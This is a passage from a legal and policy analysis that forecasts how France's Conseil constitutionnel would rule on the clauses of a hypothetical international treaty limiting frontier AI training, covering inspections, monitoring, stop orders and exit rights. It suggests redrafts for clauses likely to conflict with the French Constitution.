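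None of these commitments gives anyone a right to enter a data centre. Since the declaration is not a treaty, France did not have to ratify it. The six initial signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. No official EU representative took part.

### An example treaty

Suppose forty states, including France, agree to limit the computation that anyone may use to train a single model. They create an agency with its own inspectors, under a board of fifteen governments that includes France. The treaty draws on the researchers' proposals and mostly favours the inspectors over the host state.

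A forecast about one of the treaty's clauses is firm if past decisions leave little room for argument, and fairly firm if one step in the reasoning is open to dispute. It is weak if the Conseil has not decided a similar case, or if the result depends mainly on whether it counts AI among the fields inherent in national sovereignty.

### Declarations and escorted visits

France must tell the agency twice a year where its large data centres are, who owns them and how many AI chips they hold. It must also announce each large training run before it starts. France should not need a constitutional amendment to accept these duties, because the Conseil's 2012 fiscal treaty decision accepted a duty to report plans for public borrowing, which is closer to the core of the state than a private company's chips.

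This forecast is firm if the agency keeps the declarations confidential and the treaty requires only an announcement. Confidentiality matters because in 2016 the Conseil struck down a requirement that companies publish figures that could reveal their strategy. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes beyond an announcement, since a developer who reports a run above 10²² operations must open all its training code and data to the agency, which can refuse the run if it does not get enough access. Because this gives the agency a power to decide, the Conseil would judge it like an order to stop training.

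Declarations cover only what a state chooses to report. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

The treaty therefore adds visits, in which inspectors pick a declared data centre, give two days' notice and enter with French officials. If the operator refuses, a French judge decides whether they may enter. The Conseil would probably accept this clause. In 1999 it accepted even searches and seizures for the International Criminal Court because French authorities would carry them out, and France already receives weapons inspectors on much the same terms as these visits. This forecast is only fairly firm because it is unclear whether French officials may simply watch, as the 1999 decision suggests, or must do the work themselves, as the Conseil required in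 1980 for criminal cases.

Most of that doubt would disappear if the inspectors chose what to examine and French technicians opened the cabinets, copied the logs and read out the serial numbers. The inspectors would lose little, because if they pick racks at random once inside, an operator cannot prepare the right ones in advance. The inspectors should still bring their own instruments, as chemical weapons inspectors can.

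### Inspectors and monitors without French officials

The treaty also lets inspectors return unaccompanied, for example to check the seal on a camera at night. In 1999 the Conseil objected to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor carrying out far less intrusive acts without French judicial authorities, such as visiting a public place. A data centre is private, so a conflict with the Constitution is likely. The government's best reply would be that the 1999 rule covers only criminal investigations. Whether it does is unsettled, so the forecast is only fairly firm.

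France could instead offer to have an official at any declared site within six hours, day or night, and accept that a failure to appear counts as a breach. The operator would gain six hours' warning, which is enough to stop a job or delete records but hardly enough to move thousands of chips unnoticed. Losing the element of surprise is a real drawback while the technical alternatives remain immature.

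Cameras and power meters that the agency reads from its headquarters abroad are harder to assess. They could be seen as continuous reporting, which the 2012 decision would support, or as a permanent foreign investigation inside a French building, which the 1999 decision would count against. The Conseil has never dealt with evidence that officials collect remotely, so any forecast is weak.

The safer version would have a French body install the devices and receive the same data as the agency at the same time. This would not have to weaken verification much. If each device cryptographically signs its data as it records them, France could cut the connection but could not alter the data without the agency noticing. The treaty should also limit what the agency may do with footage of employees, as the Schengen convention did for police records.

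### Interviews with staff

Another clause lets inspectors question engineers in private. This power is very close to the one the Conseil rejected in 1999, which was to take voluntary statements. A constitutional amendment is therefore likely to be needed, though it is again unclear whether the 1999 ruling applies beyond criminal cases.

Even Scher and colleagues allow the researcher's home state to oversee such interviews, but whom France sends would affect how freely engineers speak. An official from the ministry that finances the company would frighten an engineer who knew about a hidden run. A judge forbidden to tell the government what the engineer said would frighten them less, and would better fit the Conseil's reference to *judicial* authorities. Engineers could also travel to the agency's headquarters to talk, since the 1999 ruling concerned acts on French territory. Some would still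 stay silent, so the treaty would need a way for them to report in writing, such as the whistleblower channels planned under the Paris Call.

### Defence sites

The treaty opens military computing centres to inspectors and gives France no right to refuse. In 1999 the Conseil accepted the International Criminal Court's requests for evidence partly because France could withhold documents affecting its national security. In 2011 it linked defence secrecy to the independence of the nation. The 1999 reasoning therefore does not support inspections that France cannot refuse, and the 2011 decision weighs against them. France would almost certainly need to amend its constitution to ratify the treaty.

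Supporters could point out that France cannot refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention either. But France can close off areas unrelated to the inspection, and the Conseil never reviewed that convention.

To avoid a constitutional amendment, the treaty could let an independent French body examine the military computers and report to the agency. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes a similar concession by allowing more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Inspectors could also measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside the site. The researchers think these measurements give some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of cameras, devices on the chips and inspectors inside. This redraft would weaken the treaty more than the others, because a state that wanted to cheat would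 put the forbidden run in a military building.

### Orders to stop and limits set by vote

If tests show that a model in training has dangerous abilities, the agency can order the developer to stop, and the order has immediate legal force in France. The Conseil accepted Schengen's executive committee in 1991 because its decisions had no direct effect in France, and accepted the tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2017 partly because it could not suspend a French measure. Neither reason applies to an agency that can halt a training run. However, France has long let EU institutions make binding decisions about companies in fields that the Conseil does not treat as sovereign, such as competition. The treaty would probably require a constitutional amendment, but confidence in this forecast is low.

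Alternatively, the agency could send its finding to a French regulator, which would have to order the stop within 48 hours unless a French court suspended the order. Large training runs take weeks or months, so a two-day delay will seldom matter. The greater danger is that the regulator refuses. The other parties could then respond only from outside France, for instance by cutting off chip sales. Remote switches in the chips would bypass the regulator, so they would be acceptable only if the regulator had to approve each use.

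The board can also lower the computation limit by a two-thirds majority. In its 2007 Lisbon decision, the Conseil objected to majority voting on new powers in sovereign fields, but not in other fields. The same limit would apply to a company that makes chatbots, where it looks like industrial regulation, and to a system that can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, where it looks like arms control. The Conseil is slightly more likely than not to require a constitutional amendment here, but this is the least predictable result.

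The treaty could avoid the vote by including a series of falling limits, so that France accepts every step when it ratifies. The 2012 decision suggests that a strict rule is acceptable if no other body can change it. But the parties would have to guess the right limits years ahead, and Scher and colleagues expect the same amount of computation to produce ever more capable models. Tying each step to some measure of progress would not solve this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the easier it is to tell whether a condition for relaxing a limit is met, the less accurately that condition usually tracks what matters.

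A better redraft would separate urgent changes from lasting ones. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical agency can change a limit at once when waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. This resembles the emergency visa rule that the Conseil accepted in 1992 because it was urgent and temporary. If the example treaty allowed thirty-day changes by majority and required unanimity for anything longer, the Conseil would probably accept it even in a sovereign field. The drawback is that any government on the board could block a lasting change.

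### Private auditors

To save money, the agency may send private audit firms instead of its own inspectors. The ban on delegating general police powers to private persons, which the Conseil applied in its *Air France* decision of 2021, limits this option. The ban comes from the 1789 Declaration, so it applies to any treaty, not only to EU law. Auditors who could enter against the operator's will, or give orders once inside, would probably be exercising such powers. A conflict is fairly likely, since the only disputed step is whether checks on AI companies count as "general" police.

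Auditors who see only what a company agrees to show them raise no such problem. The developers who signed the Paris Call have already promised independent experts this kind of access. The treaty could therefore use auditors as technical assistants to public officials, who would make every decision about entry. This would weaken verification only slightly, but France and the agency would have to hire more officials for work that is already labour-intensive.

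### No right to withdraw

The treaty is permanent and has no exit clause. Under the 2005 rule, such a treaty requires a constitutional amendment if it touches a sovereign field. This one almost certainly does because it sends inspectors into military sites, so the forecast is fairly firm. The point would be arguable if the treaty covered only commercial developers.

An exit clause solves the legal problem, but the other parties may worry that a state will leave and race ahead. Scher and colleagues therefore make leaving unattractive. A departing state must give twelve months' notice, say that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and then hand over or disable all its large chip clusters under foreign supervision. Even after it leaves, the other parties may take "Protective Actions" against it, which can include military strikes on its AI hardware.

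The Conseil would probably accept the notice period, which is longer than the six months it accepted in 2005 but of the same kind. It is less likely to accept the duty to give up the chips, because the only obligations it has allowed to last after exit, those in the Canadian trade agreement, lay outside the sovereign fields. A promise not to treat a strike on French territory as aggression would be hard to reconcile with the state's duty, which the Conseil named in 1985, to secure the continuity of the nation's life.

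An exit clause may weaken the treaty less than its drafters fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects and so prefer agreements they can leave. They are more likely to break an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty. Other parties can respond more easily to an open withdrawal with notice than to secret cheating.

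| Clause as drafted | Nearest decision | Amendment needed? | Forecast | Redraft | Cost to verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips, sites and runs | 2012 | No | Firm | Keep the data confidential | None |
| Escorted visits | 1999 | Probably not | Fairly firm | Inspectors choose, French technicians act | Slight |
| Visits without French officials | 1999 | Probably | Fairly firm | French official on site within six hours | Loss of surprise |
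| Remote monitors | None close | Unclear | Weak | French body installs them and shares the data | Slight if devices sign their data |
| Private interviews with staff | 1999 | Probably | Fairly firm | A judge attends and keeps silent | Fewer people talk |
| Defence sites, no right of refusal | 1999 and 2011 | Yes | Firm | Independent French body checks | High |
| Binding orders to stop training | 1991 and 2017 | Probably | Weak | French regulator gives the order within 48 hours | Regulator may refuse |
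| Limits lowered by majority vote | 2007 | Slightly more likely than not | Weak | Majority for thirty days, then unanimity | One state can block |
| Private auditors with powers of entry | 2021 | Probably | Fairly firm | Auditors assist public officials | More staff needed |
| No right to withdraw | 2005 | Probably | Fairly firm | Exit with notice | A state can leave and race |

The redrafts work only as a set, because one clause that conflicts with the Constitution is enough to require an amendment. A single new article in the Constitution can then cover all the others. If the negotiators insist on unrestricted visits to military sites, the French government gains nothing in constitutional terms by also weakening the interviews or the stop orders, and it should ask for the strongest version of every clause that it would accept on other grounds. But if it doubts that it can win a three-fifths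 majority in the Congress, it has to fix every clause in the table that carries a serious risk.

### If the United States or China stays out

An AI inspection treaty could realistically end up without the largest AI powers. France, which chairs the G7 group of rich democracies in 2026, asked its partners that autumn to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the Sénat that the United States would not join the other six members' statement. An American official described the proposal as vague and potentially bureaucratic. France plans to return to the talks in December. If the United States hesitates to share test results, getting it to accept inspections will be even harder.

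The absence of a major state would not in itself breach the reciprocity condition, which concerns only the parties to a treaty. The condition may not require every signatory to ratify before the treaty takes effect, as the Maastricht treaty did. The fiscal treaty of 2012 could take effect once twelve euro states had ratified it, and the Conseil did not object. A treaty that took effect after a set number of ratifications would therefore have a good chance of passing.

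Unequal duties among the parties are a greater risk. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs in France, but French inspectors approve none in America or China. Deputies could fairly argue that America and China are not bound in the same way as France. It is hard to know how far the Conseil would go, because nobody has tested such inequality under Article 54 and France itself has a privileged status in nuclear treaties. The example treaty avoids the problem because its inspectors work for the agency and visit every party on the same terms.

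Deputies could also argue, without relying on reciprocity, that France would be giving up a means of defence that its rivals keep. This argument falls under the essential conditions test. The treaty could partly answer it by requiring certain named states to ratify before it takes effect, though a similar rule still keeps the nuclear test-ban treaty out of force. A milder clause would let France suspend its obligations if a named state had not joined within, say, two years, or had left.

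### France alone or with the EU

The Conseil's standard of review depends on who concludes the treaty. Under Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU can conclude a treaty that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The AI Act contains such rules for commercial developers. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* notes that the Act gives the EU institutions in Brussels supervision of frontier models. The EU used this kind of power in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and France did not sign separately. But that convention excludes national defence and does not oblige its parties to apply it to activities that protect national security.

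There are three possibilities for an inspection treaty.

If the EU concluded the treaty alone, France would have nothing to ratify, and Article 54 would not apply. The Conseil could review only the French statute that implemented the treaty, and mostly just for conflicts with France's constitutional identity. The clause on private auditors would be most at risk, because the ban on delegating police powers is part of that identity. But the EU could hardly conclude the whole treaty alone, because the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

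**The EU and its members together.** The Conseil would separate clauses that fall under the EU's exclusive powers from those that fall under powers shared with member states, as it did for the Canadian trade agreement in 2017. Visits to commercial data centres would be the hardest to classify. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and access the models, including their source code, but it does not provide for officials to enter data centres. One could argue that a right of entry adds to the common rules without affecting them, so France keeps its say. A member state would also want a declaration like the one attached to the Canadian agreement, so that the EU could not cast a vote on the agency's board in matters of national power without every member's consent.

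If the treaty were about security, France could join by itself, as it did with the chemical and nuclear treaties. The Conseil would then apply its full test to every clause.

To keep the EU out of the negotiations, the French government would have to argue that the treaty concerns national security, but to persuade the Conseil to accept majority voting and stop orders, it would have to argue that the treaty regulates an industry. Opponents would quote whichever argument suited them. A government that mainly wanted to avoid a constitutional amendment would have reason to involve the EU as much as possible, but that course would most anger the parties that want to limit EU power.

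In July 2026, France and Germany agreed to work more closely on evaluating frontier models, partly to strengthen the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. Alliancy reports that the French participants included the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, a body under the Prime Minister, and the ministry department responsible for business.

### The argument that frontier AI is a matter of defence

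Opponents could challenge the whole treaty, including the escorted visits, without relying on any particular clause. They would start with how the French government already describes frontier AI. Macron said in November that its rapid progress creates real risks for collective security. The evaluations planned under the Paris Call focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on loss of control. Scher and colleagues mention that other versions of their agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities. If a country's ability to break into other countries' networks, or protect its own, depends on having the best models, those models are part of its defence, and defence is the clearest example of a sovereign field.

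The argument then relies on the Maastricht decision. In 1992 the Conseil found a conflict even though France kept a vote on the conversion rates for its currency, because France was permanently giving up a whole field. On this view, a state that promises not to train the most capable models also gives up a field. Escorting the inspectors does not remove the conflict, because the visit itself enforces the loss. Even if a French official opens the cabinet, France has agreed that others may check whether it is developing a means of defence.

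This is a serious argument, and the Conseil's habit of naming sovereign fields without giving reasons makes it more likely to succeed. But it addresses only the first step of the test. The Conseil has accepted many commitments in sovereign fields, including criminal justice, where it let France give up a criminal penalty in 1985 and let French authorities carry out searches at an international court's request in 1999. It has usually objected when another body would decide in France's place, as the European Central Bank would have done with the currency, or when France would be unable to leave. If an AI inspection treaty sets the limit in its text, has French officials present at each visit and includes an exit clause, the only decision another body makes is which site to visit.

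The argument also helps the treaty's supporters, because the more closely frontier AI resembles a weapon, the more naturally a treaty to control it fits paragraph 15 of the 1946 Preamble, which allows limits on sovereignty for the sake of peace. France has already renounced chemical weapons and nuclear tests by treaty without amending its constitution, although the Conseil was never asked to review either treaty.

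The argument is strongest for emergencies, which the Conseil had in mind in 2005 when it objected to a treaty that France could not leave. An exit clause with twelve months' notice would keep France bound for a long time by the standards of AI. The Conseil accepted six months' notice in 2005, but that treaty concerned executions, which a government does not need to survive a war. A cautious drafter would therefore add a right to suspend inspections at once when the nation faces an exceptional danger, with a duty to explain the reasons to the other parties. The other parties would then be unable to inspect French data centres during a crisis, when they would most want to know what France was training.
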